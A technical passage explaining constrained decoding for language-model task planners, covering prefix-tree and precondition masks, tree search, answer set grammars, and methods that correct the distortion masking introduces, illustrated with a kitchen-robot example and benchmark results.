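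However, the weights do not guarantee that a plan uses only objects that exist. Suppose a user asks the kitchen robot to load a plate, but there is only a cup on the counter. After "grab(", the language model gives "plate" a probability of 0.98 and "cup" 0.02. An object detector has found no plate, so it scores "plate" 0.03 and "cup" 0.9. The products are 0.029 for the plate and 0.018 for the cup, so the program chooses "plate" even though there is none. A confident enough language model can outweigh any score above zero, and a learned score may also be wrong. Even the safety rule in *Grounded Decoding*, which was meant to be strict, gave commands involving knives or red boxes a small positive score, because a zero could have reduced the whole product to zero. If g took only the values zero and one and the program rescaled the remaining probabilities, the method would become a mask.

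### Building a prefix tree from the scene

A program can build a mask that permits only real names by storing them in a trie, also called a prefix tree. Take the kitchen with two cups and one dishwasher. The program first gives each object a unique name, then fills the blanks in the four actions with every object of the right type. This gives seven permitted steps:

```
start
├── open(dishwasher)
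├── grab(cup_
│   ├── 1)
│   └── 2)
└── put-
    ├── in(cup_
    │   ├── 1,dishwasher)
    │   └── 2,dishwasher)
    └── down(cup_
        ├── 1)
        └── 2)
```

At the start of a step, the mask allows only tokens that begin one of the three branches. After "grab(", it blocks "plate", "mug" and "dishwasher", so the model has to continue with "cup_". The model then chooses between "1" and "2" and cannot name a third cup. Once the step is complete, the program returns to the top of the tree. Names that begin other names need special handling. If the kitchen also had a cupboard, a tree of bare names would have to let the model either stop after "cup" or continue with "board".

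When someone takes the second cup away, the program deletes its three branches, leaving four permitted steps. This updating is the main difference from a grammar that a developer writes once. The tree represents names and types but not the state of the hand or the door, so it cannot rule out every invalid plan. With both cups present, it permits 7³ = 343 three-step plans, of which only 10 are valid.

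Restricting a model to names that exist predates its use in planning. GENRE, which De Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021, used a prefix tree so that a model could name only entries in a knowledge base. The tree stored each name as one fixed sequence of tokens. Xu and Bouyarmane compared this kind of tree with their own tree of characters, which also accepts other ways of splitting a name into tokens. For 100 names, the token tree took 4.5 milliseconds to build and the character tree took 31. Build times were about equal at 1,000 names, and at 10,000 the character tree was seven times as fast. Either would be fast enough for a kitchen robot with a few dozen objects.

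A more recent example is *MIRA* (2025), which suggests commands to smartphone users. The model first reasons in free text. When it writes the marker that ends the reasoning, the program restricts its output to a tree of the phone's permitted instructions. After "save", for instance, the model can continue with "home", "address", "email" or "phone", and after "phone" with "number". The program rebuilds the tree whenever the set of instructions changes.

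Yidou-Weng and colleagues likewise restrict a robot planner to known action names and suitable arguments. They add separate rules about the order of actions because well-formed plans can still fail to reach the goal, as their tests on small models showed.

### An early version for text games

Text adventure games posed the same problem before large language models were in wide use. In *Zork I*, a player types commands such as "put egg in nest". The game recognizes 697 words, so there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ possible five-word combinations. The agent in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) chooses one of the game's 237 command templates and then fills in at most two blanks, which reduces the number to about 10⁸.

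To fill the blanks sensibly, the agent keeps a knowledge graph, a set of triples of the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩ that it extracts from the game's descriptions and updates after every move. If Gₜ is the graph at step t and V is the game's vocabulary, the permitted objects are

mₜ = {o : o ∈ Gₜ and o ∈ V}

The agent can therefore name a lantern only after reading about one. Like a prefix tree, this restriction acts as a mask, but the agent builds the list of allowed words from its own reading of the game, so a mistake in that reading can block a useful word. Some puzzles also require a word the agent has not yet read, so the program unmasks random vocabulary words with a small probability.

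Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht report that the agent scored higher with the mask than without it on 10 of 28 games, lower on 6 and the same on the rest. In the game *Deephome*, it averaged 1 point with the mask and 29 without it. Restricting the agent to known objects speeds up exploration when the list is good, but it can also prevent the agent from reaching the reward.

### Duplicates, synonyms and unseen objects

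Unique names such as cup_1 and cup_2 ensure that a plan refers to a cup that exists, but not that it refers to the right one. If only one cup is dirty, the names don't identify it. Huang and colleagues' 2022 method assumed one object of each kind, so it could not handle a task such as stacking two plates. Gramopadhye and Szafir's method favored objects close to those used in the previous step and penalized repeated pairs of action and object, so that an agent setting a table would pick up different plates. On 23 plans that would otherwise have repeated such pairs, this raised the share of executable steps from 42.6% to 58.6%. Distance does not always identify the right object, though. In one of their examples, the agent grabs pillow 239 and then puts pillow 240 on the bed.

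Descriptions work better than numbers when the user has a particular object in mind. In *SG-CoT* (2026), a robot turns its observations into a scene graph, a record of objects, their attributes and their spatial relations. The language model can query the graph, for example for everything red, before it commits to an action. If the graph does not resolve the ambiguity, the model asks the user. A mask could then restrict the plan to the object that the query or the user identified.

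Synonyms are another source of false names. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) replaced object names in simulated scenes with synonyms and asked 12 models to write the goal of a task. One scene contained a pail, a basin and some detergent, and the task was to leave the soap in the bucket and place the bucket next to the sink. A model correctly put the detergent in the pail but placed a "bucket" next to the basin. In VirtualHome, GPT-4o used the original name in 27% of the cases checked.

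A prefix tree would block "bucket", but it might not lead the model to "pail", because the mask ignores meaning. If the model begins with the token "b", which is legal because "basin" is in the tree, the tree then forces it to finish the wrong word. Mapping by text similarity works better here, since "bucket" and "pail" have similar vectors. A developer can also add common synonyms to the tree and have the program convert each one to the same object afterwards.

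A prefix tree built from the visible scene has no branch for a cup inside a closed cupboard, so objects the robot has not yet seen need a different solution. SayCan's list contained search skills for a fixed set of objects, so a plan could begin with "find a sponge" before the robot had seen one. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) uses a more open design for an agent's memory. The program normally restricts the model to concepts already in a prefix tree, but when something new appears in a conversation, the model names it freely and the program adds the name to the tree. A robot using this design would need to check that the new object is really there, because an invented name added to the tree would be permitted in every later plan.

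### When the needed object is missing

The most serious problem occurs when the list contains nothing suitable. If the user asks for a plate and the only item in the tree is a cup, the model may give "plate" a probability of 0.98 after "grab(", but the mask raises "cup" from 0.02 to 1. The plan passes every name check, and the robot loads the wrong object. Without the mask, the model would have written grab(plate), which a plan checker would have rejected.

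Models substitute objects even when no mask forces them to. In another part of the *HEAL* tests, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced everything in the scene with unrelated objects, which made the task impossible. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another model's response stated that there was no cat to pick up and substituted picking up some clothes. More often the models named the missing object anyway. In VirtualHome, they did so in 61% of the cases checked for GPT-4o and 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model that explicitly refused some of these tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. A mask would have prevented all of the false names, but it could have turned many into substitutions like the shower.

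Experiments with constrained models have found similar errors. *ORDER* (2026) had small language models write behaviour trees, a nested format for robot programs, and enforced the full grammar at every token. This made the output worse because the mask led the models to choose legal tokens that did not fit the intended plan. Fixing only the opening of the output and leaving the rest free worked better. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) found tool calls that satisfied the schema but used the wrong one of several permitted values.

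Restricting output to real names can still improve accuracy. Xu and Bouyarmane tested prefix trees on classification, where the correct label was always on the list. In 21 of 24 combinations of model and task, the most accurate method used a prefix tree. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of bank customers' questions, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 24.8%, so about three-quarters of the answers were still wrong even though all of them were real labels.

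Evidence suggests that adding an option such as "none of these" to the tree is not enough to handle a missing object. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 language models multiple-choice exam questions and found that performance fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the right answer, whatever the model's size. The drop was 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, so models may recognize a missing answer more easily when they can work out the right one. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a paper on choosing software tools, cites an experiment in which restricting a model to a list of tool names made it better at picking the right tool but worse at declining when no tool was suitable.

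Results on exam questions and tool choices may not apply to planning, and newer models may decline more reliably. But the models in the *HEAL* planning tests also seldom declined, although they were free to return an empty goal. The cut-off in nearest-action mapping had the opposite fault of sometimes ending plans that should have continued.

It is therefore safer to have a program check for missing objects than to rely on the model alone to notice them. Before planning starts, the program can have the model list in free text the objects the task needs, compare that list with the scene, and ask the user about anything it cannot match. During generation, it can also monitor Z, the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens before rescaling. In the plate example, Z is only 0.02 when the model chooses what to grab. A low value may just mean that the model preferred a synonym or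 a different format, but it would be a reason to stop and check before the robot picks up the cup.

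## Allowing only actions whose preconditions hold, and searching among them

A prefix tree of real names still lets the model put a cup into a closed dishwasher, because the tree doesn't track the state. A program can track it by simulating the plan as the model writes it. Before each action, the program works out which actions are applicable and builds the tree from those alone, so an action may be allowed at one point in a plan but not at another.

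### The state-dependent mask

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan and colleagues build a mask from A(s), the set of applicable actions in a state s. Write text(a) for the string that names the action a, such as "grab(cup)". The strings that the model may write in state s are

L(s) = {text(a) : a ∈ A(s)}

If u is the part of the current action that the model has already written, and V is the vocabulary, the allowed tokens are

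M(s, u) = {v ∈ V : uv is a prefix of some string in L(s)}

The program applies this mask as it would a grammar's. When the model finishes naming an action, the program computes the successor state, lists the actions applicable in that state, and builds the next mask from them. Between actions, the mask also allows the token that ends the plan.

In the kitchen with one cup and a closed dishwasher, the robot can start by opening the dishwasher or grabbing the cup. Suppose the model gives "grab" a probability of 0.6, "open" 0.3 and "put" 0.1. The mask removes "put", which raises "grab" to 0.67 and "open" to 0.33. With greedy decoding, the model writes grab(cup), and the program then updates the state.

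The only applicable action is now put-down(cup). The mask lets the model write "put-" but then allows only "down", blocking "in" even if the model gives it a probability of 0.99. The robot puts the cup back on the counter, and the kitchen returns to its starting state.

The mask also works with networks that never learned ordinary language. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) applies a version of it to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained specifically to plan. The program simulates each action, masks the inapplicable ones, and stops as soon as the simulated state satisfies the goal.

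### Why every finished plan is valid

The guarantee follows by induction on the number of completed actions. Let aᵢ be the i-th action that the model completes and sᵢ the state that the program has recorded at that point. The claim is that, for every i, the first i actions form a valid plan that leads to sᵢ.

For i = 0, the plan is empty and the program has recorded the starting state, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds for some i. The mask lets the model complete a string only if that string is in L(sᵢ), so the next action belongs to A(sᵢ). Its preconditions therefore hold in the state after the first i actions, and the longer plan is also valid. The program then applies the action's effects, so sᵢ₊₁ is also correct. By induction, the claim holds for plans of any length. The mask allows the end token only between actions, so a finished plan never contains an incomplete action.

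The proof requires that each string names exactly one action and that no action's name begins with another's, which the closing bracket ensures in the kitchen example. It requires nothing of the language model, so even a network with random weights would write only valid plans. But "valid" means valid in the world model, and Albinhassan and colleagues point out that the guarantee extends to the robot's surroundings only if the world model is sound and each name refers to the right object.

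This mask also always leaves the model at least one allowed token. The model can complete any action the mask lets it begin, and it can stop after any action because the actions so far already form a valid plan. For example, once the cup is in the dishwasher, no action is applicable and the mask allows only the end token.

### Valid plans that never reach the goal

A model that grabbed the cup first may grab it again after putting it down, and it could repeat the two actions until it reaches the token cap. Every such plan would be valid. Of the 1,024 possible five-step plans in the kitchen, six are valid and two put the cup in the dishwasher.

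The program could allow the end token only when the goal holds. Every finished plan would then succeed, but the model might never finish. It could keep picking the cup up and putting it down, or take a step it cannot undo, such as using up the only dishwasher tablet before loading the cup. To prevent this, the mask would have to allow an action only if some successful plan begins with the steps so far and that action. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining the meaning of generated programs, treats constrained decoding in general as this kind of test, which it calls realizability checking. The test is easy for preconditions alone, but for goals it requires deciding whether a successful plan exists. This is the PSPACE-complete problem that classical planners face, and the program would have to solve it again before every action.

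Some approximations need less computation. One reweights tokens by an estimate of how likely they are to lead to a satisfactory ending, as Yidou-Weng and colleagues do with automata and lookahead. Another lets the model try many valid plans, scores how close each comes to the goal, and goes back to the more promising ones.

### Searching over tokens

Monte Carlo tree search is a method of this second kind, best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of partial outputs, in which each branch adds one token. In each of many simulations, the program follows the most promising branches from the root to the edge of the tree, adds a branch for each token the mask allows there, and has the model complete the plan under the mask. It then scores the plan and uses the score to update every branch on the path.

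A node n in the tree consists of a state and a partly written action. At each node, the program chooses the allowed token v with the highest

Q(n, v) + c · p(v | n) · √N(n) / (1 + N(n, v))

Q(n, v) is the average score of the plans found so far through v, and p(v | n) is the language model's probability for v after masking. N(n) is the number of simulations that have passed through the node, N(n, v) is the number of those that then chose v, and c is a constant. The second term is large for tokens that have a high probability under the model and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them. The language model therefore influences what the search tries first, and later choices depend increasingly on the scores.

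The score of a plan π that ends in state s_π is

V(π) = R if the goal G holds in s_π, and −h(s_π, G) − λ|π| otherwise.

R is a positive reward, |π| is the plan's length, and λ sets a small penalty for each step, which discourages loops. The planning heuristic h estimates how many actions separate the final state from the goal. Planning researchers have general methods for computing such estimates from any PDDL description. A common one is to pretend that actions never delete facts, find a plan for this easier problem, and count its steps. The kitchen has five reachable states:

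| Actions taken so far | Applicable actions | Heuristic estimate | Actual steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | open, grab | 3 | 3 |
| open | grab | 2 | 2 |
| grab | put-down | 3 | 4 |
| open, grab | put-in, put-down | 1 | 1 |
| open, grab, put-in | None | 0 | 0 |

Only the estimate after the early grab is wrong. In the easier problem, the robot still holds the cup after putting it down, so it never has to grab the cup again.

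Suppose c is 2.5, λ is 0.1, R is 1 and untried tokens start with a Q of zero. The first simulation follows "grab", and the model completes the plan as "grab, put down". The cup is back on the counter, three steps from the goal, so the plan scores −3.2. At the root, "grab" now totals −3.2 + 2.5 × 0.67 × 1/2, or about −2.4, while "open" totals 0 + 2.5 × 0.33 × 1, or about 0.8. The second simulation therefore starts by opening the dishwasher, although its probability under the model is half that of grabbing the cup. If the model then completes the plan by adding the steps of grabbing the cup and putting it in, the plan reaches the goal and the search stops.

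Albinhassan and colleagues state that the chance of this search finding a successful plan approaches one as the number of simulations grows, provided that the tree is finite and contains such a plan, the mask never blocks an applicable action, and every allowed token has a positive probability. This guarantee doesn't cover any fixed number of simulations. Their own search stopped after 250 seconds per task, and failing to find a plan in that time doesn't show that the task is impossible. They also set the search to consider 16 tokens at each node, so the guarantee could fail in a scene where more than 16 are legal at once.

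### Preconditions inside a grammar

The PDDL mask needs one program to handle the text and another to track the state. Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026), in *SEM-CTRL*, instead put both kinds of rule into an answer set grammar, a context-free grammar with logical conditions attached to its rules. In the kitchen, the rule for grabbing an item might look like this:

```
grab ::= "grab(" item ")" {
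    :- not hand_empty.
    :- item(X)@2, not on_counter(X).
}
```

The first line is an ordinary grammar rule. Each line in braces describes a situation that must not occur. The first rejects the action if the hand is not empty. In the second, "@2" refers to the second part of the grammar rule, which is the item, so the condition rejects grabbing anything not on the counter. A separate background section lists the facts that hold at the start. If the developer deletes everything in braces, a plain context-free grammar remains.

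The conditions are written in answer set programming, a logic language whose solvers look for a set of facts that satisfies every rule. A parse tree shows how the grammar rules produce a text, and a text belongs to the grammar if at least one of its parse trees satisfies all the conditions. During generation, the program keeps every partial parse tree that fits the text so far. It allows a token only if at least one of these trees can include it without violating a condition. In the SEM-CTRL experiments, this left 1 to 15 allowed tokens at each point.

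Such grammars can also express rules that have nothing to do with actions. A context-free grammar can describe a run of a's followed by b's and then c's, but it cannot require all three runs to have the same length. An answer set grammar does this by counting the letters in each run and rejecting the text if the counts differ. Albinhassan and colleagues used the same approach for Sudoku and graph coloring. However, checking the conditions can take exponential time in the worst case, and a developer has to know answer set programming to write them.

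The planning grammar lets the model write the word "end" only once the goal holds, and the model may not add any action after that. A plan that breaks off earlier without the word still counts as valid. The grammar therefore specifies when to stop but not how to reach the goal, which is left to the tree search.

### SEM-CTRL on Blocksworld

Albinhassan and colleagues tested SEM-CTRL on 600 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Each problem is small, with three to five blocks, and takes 2 to 16 steps to solve (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*). SEM-CTRL scored plans with the relaxed heuristic described above plus a penalty for length.

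| System | Valid plans | Successful plans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, unaided | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unaided | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B with SEM-CTRL | 100% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SEM-CTRL | 100% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with SEM-CTRL | 100% | 96.8% |
| o1-preview, unaided | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unaided | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini, unaided | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The one-billion-parameter model went from solving nothing to solving almost three-quarters of the problems. With the 70B model, SEM-CTRL significantly outperformed o1-preview, but its differences from DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could be due to chance. The three models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, which wrote valid plans at least 94% of the time without external rules.

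Another experiment on 50 of the problems separated the effects of the rules and the search. "Best of many" in the table below means that the program sampled many complete plans, discarded any that broke the rules and kept the one with the best score. It sampled up to 200 plans per problem from the 1B model and 50 from the 70B model.

| Method | Rules enforced | Success, Llama 1B | Success, Llama 70B |
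|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy plan | None | 0% | 30% |
| Single greedy plan | Grammar | 0% | 30% |
| Single greedy plan | Grammar and preconditions | 6% | 40% |
| Best of many | None | 6% | 66% |
| Best of many | Grammar | 6% | 66% |
| Best of many | Grammar and preconditions | 56% | 90% |
| Tree search | None | 12% | 46% |
| Tree search | Grammar | 38% | 62% |
| Tree search | Grammar and preconditions | 76% | 98% |

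The grammar alone did not improve single greedy plans because both models already wrote well-formed plans every time. Enforcing preconditions made every plan valid, but the 70B model still reached the goal on only 40% of the problems. Adding the search raised that to 98%.

Much of that gain was possible without tree search. Sampling 50 valid plans and keeping the best solved 90% of the problems, only four fewer than the tree search. For the 1B model, the difference was ten problems. A developer who already has the mask and a way to test for the goal could therefore get most of the benefit on small problems by sampling plans in a simple loop.

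SEM-CTRL generated an average of 589 tokens per Blocksworld problem with the 70B model, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini and 2,458 for o1-preview. Token counts don't include the time spent checking the logical conditions, which added 36 seconds per problem to the time needed to run the network. Checking took an average of 123 seconds on the tasks that involved matching counts of letters, because they produce much deeper parse trees.

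### From camera images to a plan

Each problem in SEM-CTRL's planning tests specified the starting state, but a household robot has to discover it. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, by the same three researchers and Yuming Feng, extends the method to this setting and splits the work into two phases.

In the first phase, a vision-language model searches for the objects mentioned in the goal. At each step, it receives an image from the robot's viewpoint and chooses from a short list of exploration skills, such as going to a table, opening a fridge or looking around. It also reports facts about the scene based on the image. A control program, which the paper calls a harness, checks these facts before accepting them. It records an object's location only if several viewpoints support it or the robot has successfully interacted with the object there. The model can therefore use general knowledge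 to search the fridge for milk, but the harness does not record that milk is there until one of these conditions is met.

The second phase uses no images. The program combines the recorded facts with a PDDL domain file and runs the masked tree search. The robot then carries out the whole plan without further feedback. A fixed set of rules converts each benchmark's own symbolic goal into the planner's format, so the tests did not measure whether the model could work out a goal from a person's request.

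Albinhassan and colleagues tested the method on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, a simulator in which an agent must find objects and then clean, heat, cool or move them. They compared it with direct policies, in which a model takes the current image as input and chooses one action at a time.

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase method, Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
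| Two-phase method, Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Two-phase method, Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct policy, Qwen3.5-4B | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct policy, Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct policy, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The two-phase method has an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to planning. Its harness records what the robot has inspected and offers only sensible exploration skills, while a direct policy has to keep track of everything itself. However, the direct policies received feedback after every action on whether it had worked, and the second phase did not.

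The next comparison is a fairer test of the planning method because only the second phase changes. Every method started from the state that a model of the same size had recorded in the first phase.

| Second phase | VirtualHome, 4B | VirtualHome, 27B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy plan, no mask | 66.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Written reasoning, no mask | 47.0% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 16.9% |
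| Greedy plan with mask | 84.0% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Tree search, no mask | 78.0% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 29.2% |
| Tree search with mask | 94.5% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, the 27B model did about equally well with the mask, the search or both, and none of the differences was significant. In ALFWorld, it solved 32.3% of the tasks with the mask alone, 29.2% with the search alone and 95.5% with both. The 9B model showed the same pattern.

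The likely reason is plan length. The 27B model's successful plans had at most eight actions in VirtualHome and up to 30 in ALFWorld. If an unmasked model chooses an applicable action 90% of the time, an eight-step plan is valid with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so a search that tries a few dozen plans will find many valid ones. For a 30-step plan the figure is about 4%, and the search wastes nearly all its simulations on impossible plans. Masking prevents this waste, but masked greedy decoding produces only one plan, and a long plan has many steps at which the model can choose an applicable action that doesn't lead to the goal.

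Masked search also used fewer tokens. With models of the same size, unmasked search used up to 1.5 times as many, and written reasoning used up to four times as many. Most of the remaining failures came from the first phase, when the model missed an object or recorded the wrong location.

### What the language model adds

Both systems combine a mask, a planning heuristic and a language model, but the mask and heuristic can work without the language model. In the kitchen, a program that always takes the action with the lowest heuristic estimate opens the dishwasher, grabs the cup and puts it in. Even a program that chose among the applicable actions at random would get the cup into the dishwasher within ten actions 81% of the time, because the mask leaves so few wrong choices.

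Neither study shows that the language model helps the planning, because neither reports either of two tests that could show this. The first would keep the mask, the heuristic and the search budget but give all allowed tokens equal probability. The second would give the same world model to a classical planner.

Other work provides the result of the second test for the Blocksworld problems. Valmeekam and colleagues ran Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, on PlanBench's 600 problems, and it solved all of them in an average of 0.265 seconds on a personal computer. SEM-CTRL spent more than 100 times as long just checking its conditions and solved fewer problems.

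The SEM-CTRL experiments show that a better language model makes the search more efficient. On the 50-problem set, the search examined an average of 71 complete plans per problem with the 1B model and 19 with the 70B model. Albinhassan and colleagues also trained the 1B model on example plans. With the full training set, the average fell from 71 plans to 13, and success rose from 76% to 88%. But with only 5% of the training data, success fell from 76% to 58%. A model's probabilities can therefore make the search worse, and searching with the 1B model without this training might work no better than searching with equal probabilities.

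In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, the choice of model seems to matter even less for planning. Without the mask or the search, the 27B model solved six times as many ALFWorld tasks as the 4B model. With both, the two were within about five points of each other, and only the 4B model failed because the search ran out of time. Albinhassan and colleagues' heuristic is a weighted average of several measures from Fast Downward, including one they call the remaining plan cost. Fast Downward may obtain that cost by finding a plan from the current state, in which case it has already solved the task before the search uses the language model's preferences.

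Language models have more to offer where classical planners struggle, such as on very large problems. In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) divided large problems into subproblems for Fast Downward and called on a language model only when the planner ran out of time. They compared having the model choose among the applicable actions, as it does under a state-dependent mask, with having it predict an intermediate state for the planner to aim for. Predicting intermediate states worked better, which suggests that choosing the next legal action may not be the best use of a language model's knowledge.

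Worlds with many objects are another difficulty. In *MinePlanner* (2023), a benchmark of building tasks in the game Minecraft, Fast Downward ran out of memory on most tasks while translating the problem into its internal form, before the search began. When the translation succeeded, the search took a few seconds at most. A state-dependent mask needs only the actions applicable in the current state, which is a much shorter list. But a system that takes its heuristic from Fast Downward would probably run out of memory too.

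A language model can also supply the heuristic. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) used a model's output to guide a simple search that repeatedly moves to the most promising next state. This method succeeded on household tasks at a rate 22 percentage points higher than similar systems, and its plans were consistently executable. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) had language models write heuristics for a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. With one model and one search method fixed in advance for each type of problem, the planner solved 91 problems within 10,000 search steps, compared with 83 and 86 for two standard heuristics.

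A language model is most clearly useful when the robot doesn't know where things are, because a planning heuristic can count the steps to a cup only if the state includes the cup's location. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (2023) used a language model both to guess where objects were likely to be and to suggest actions for a tree search. The combination outperformed both the search alone and the model alone. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* also relies on this kind of knowledge, but in its first phase, when the model decides where to look.

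A language model might also choose better among successful plans. If the world model allows a robot to wipe the table with either a sponge or a clean shirt, the heuristic ranks the two equally, while a language model would probably choose the sponge. Neither study measured this, because both counted a plan as a success whenever the goal held at the end.

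## Looking ahead so that constraints do not distort the plan

Tree search finds out where an action leads by trying it many times. A program that writes only one plan has to choose each token without that information. A mask helps little, because it removes forbidden tokens but keeps the proportions among the others. A legal token that the model favors therefore stays likely even if it nearly always leads to a bad plan.

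### How a mask changes the mix of plans

Suppose a model planning in the kitchen assigns probability 0.8 to starting with grab(cup) and 0.2 to starting with open(dishwasher). After grab(cup), it usually proposes opening the door while the hand is full, and it assigns only 0.05 to put-down(cup), the one applicable action. After open(dishwasher), the one applicable action is grab(cup), and the model assigns it 0.9. For simplicity, suppose also that every plan with an applicable second action reaches the goal.

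Without constraints, 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the model's plans start with "grab" and succeed, while 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% start with "open" and succeed. Of the 22% that succeed, 4/22 ≈ 18% start with "grab" and 18/22 ≈ 82% start with "open".

A mask produces a very different mix of plans. Both first actions are applicable and can still lead to the goal, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. At the second action, it raises both the 0.05 and the 0.9 to 1. Every plan now succeeds, but 80% of them (all of them with greedy decoding) start with the early grab and take at least five steps instead of three.

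Call an output acceptable if it satisfies the whole constraint, and let F(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text x, ends with an acceptable output. Among the model's acceptable outputs that begin with x, the share that continue with token v is

p(v | x, acceptable) = p(v | x) · F(xv) / F(x)

A mask replaces every positive F(xv) with 1 and then rescales the probabilities. In the example, F is 0.05 after "grab" and 0.9 after "open", but the mask sets both to 1.

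Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed this effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its answers did. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, and only 30% of the answers ended in 1. The model had given 0 and 1 similar probabilities as the first digit, and after a 0 the grammar forced the other four digits to be 0. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model with no preference between the digits. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but the mask gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

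### Why an exact correction is impractical

The simplest way to get the right mix is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the program discards every unacceptable output. This takes 1/F attempts on average, or between four and five in the kitchen example. It is impractical when the model almost never produces an acceptable output, which is also when constraints are most useful.

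The alternative is to compute F and use it to choose each token. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that this is intractable in general. They take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and build a model that writes m random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more symbol before stopping. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability that the output stops right after the bits equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2ᵐ. Computing this probability exactly would therefore count the solutions of any formula, so the task is #P-hard, the counting equivalent of NP-hard. The proof's only constraint is that the output has length m, which a small automaton can express.

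This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out good estimates for ordinary plans. Pachet and Roy also point out an exception. If a model summarizes everything it has read in one of a limited number of internal states, a program can compute F exactly for any constraint an automaton can express. Large language models don't have this property, but a simpler model that imitates one can have it.

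### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues call the problem of sampling from the right distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and improves with each sample. It keeps an estimate F̃ that is 1 for any permitted text it has not yet explored and 0 for any forbidden text. After each sample, it works backwards from the end and updates every prefix x of that sample:

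F̃(x) = Σᵥ p(v | x) · F̃(xv)

In the kitchen, the first sample will probably start with "grab". The program then finds that the model gave 95% of the probability to forbidden continuations, so it lowers the estimate for "grab" from 1 to 0.05. For the next sample, "grab" scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and "open" scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so their shares are 17% and 83%. Once the program has also sampled a plan starting with "open", the shares become 18% and 82%, which is correct.

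A realistic task has far more prefixes to explore. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, and on some problems the distribution barely improved. On one programming problem where ASAp converged quickly, it produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for plain masking. On another where it converged slowly, it produced 69 correct samples and plain masking produced 363, because the mask's distortion happened to favor the right answer. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems.

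ASAp makes little sense for a robot that needs one plan, since its estimates apply only to the request it has been sampling. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) offers a compromise between masking and ASAp. When the model generates a forbidden token, masking steps back one token, ASAp starts again from the beginning, and this method steps back a random distance, most often to a recent token the model was uncertain about. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a complete output. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra computation to training, using reinforcement learning to adapt the model while the mask is in place.

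### Sequential Monte Carlo

Another way to correct the distortion is to write several plans in parallel and shift effort towards the ones that are going well. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed this for language models, at a cost similar to that of beam search. The program keeps N partial outputs, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. It then repeats three steps:

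1. Extend each particle by one token, sampled under the mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by Z(x), the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before the mask rescaled them.
3. Draw N new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and give them all equal weight.

In the kitchen example with ten particles, about eight start with "grab" and two with "open". At the second action, the program multiplies the weight of each "grab" particle by 0.05 and of each "open" particle by 0.9. The total weights are 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so after the redraw about 18% of the particles start with "grab" and 82% with "open".

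The result is exact only as the number of particles, N, grows without limit. With ten particles, there is an 11% chance that all of them start with "grab", in which case redrawing cannot bring "open" back.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, added checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. The program runs such a check only on the N particles and multiplies each particle's weight by the result. In a Blocksworld test, Llama 3.1 8B received a description of the goal in English, the starting state and a plan known to reach the goal, and it had to write the goal in PDDL. The slow check simulated the known plan and tested whether the goal written so far held in the final state.

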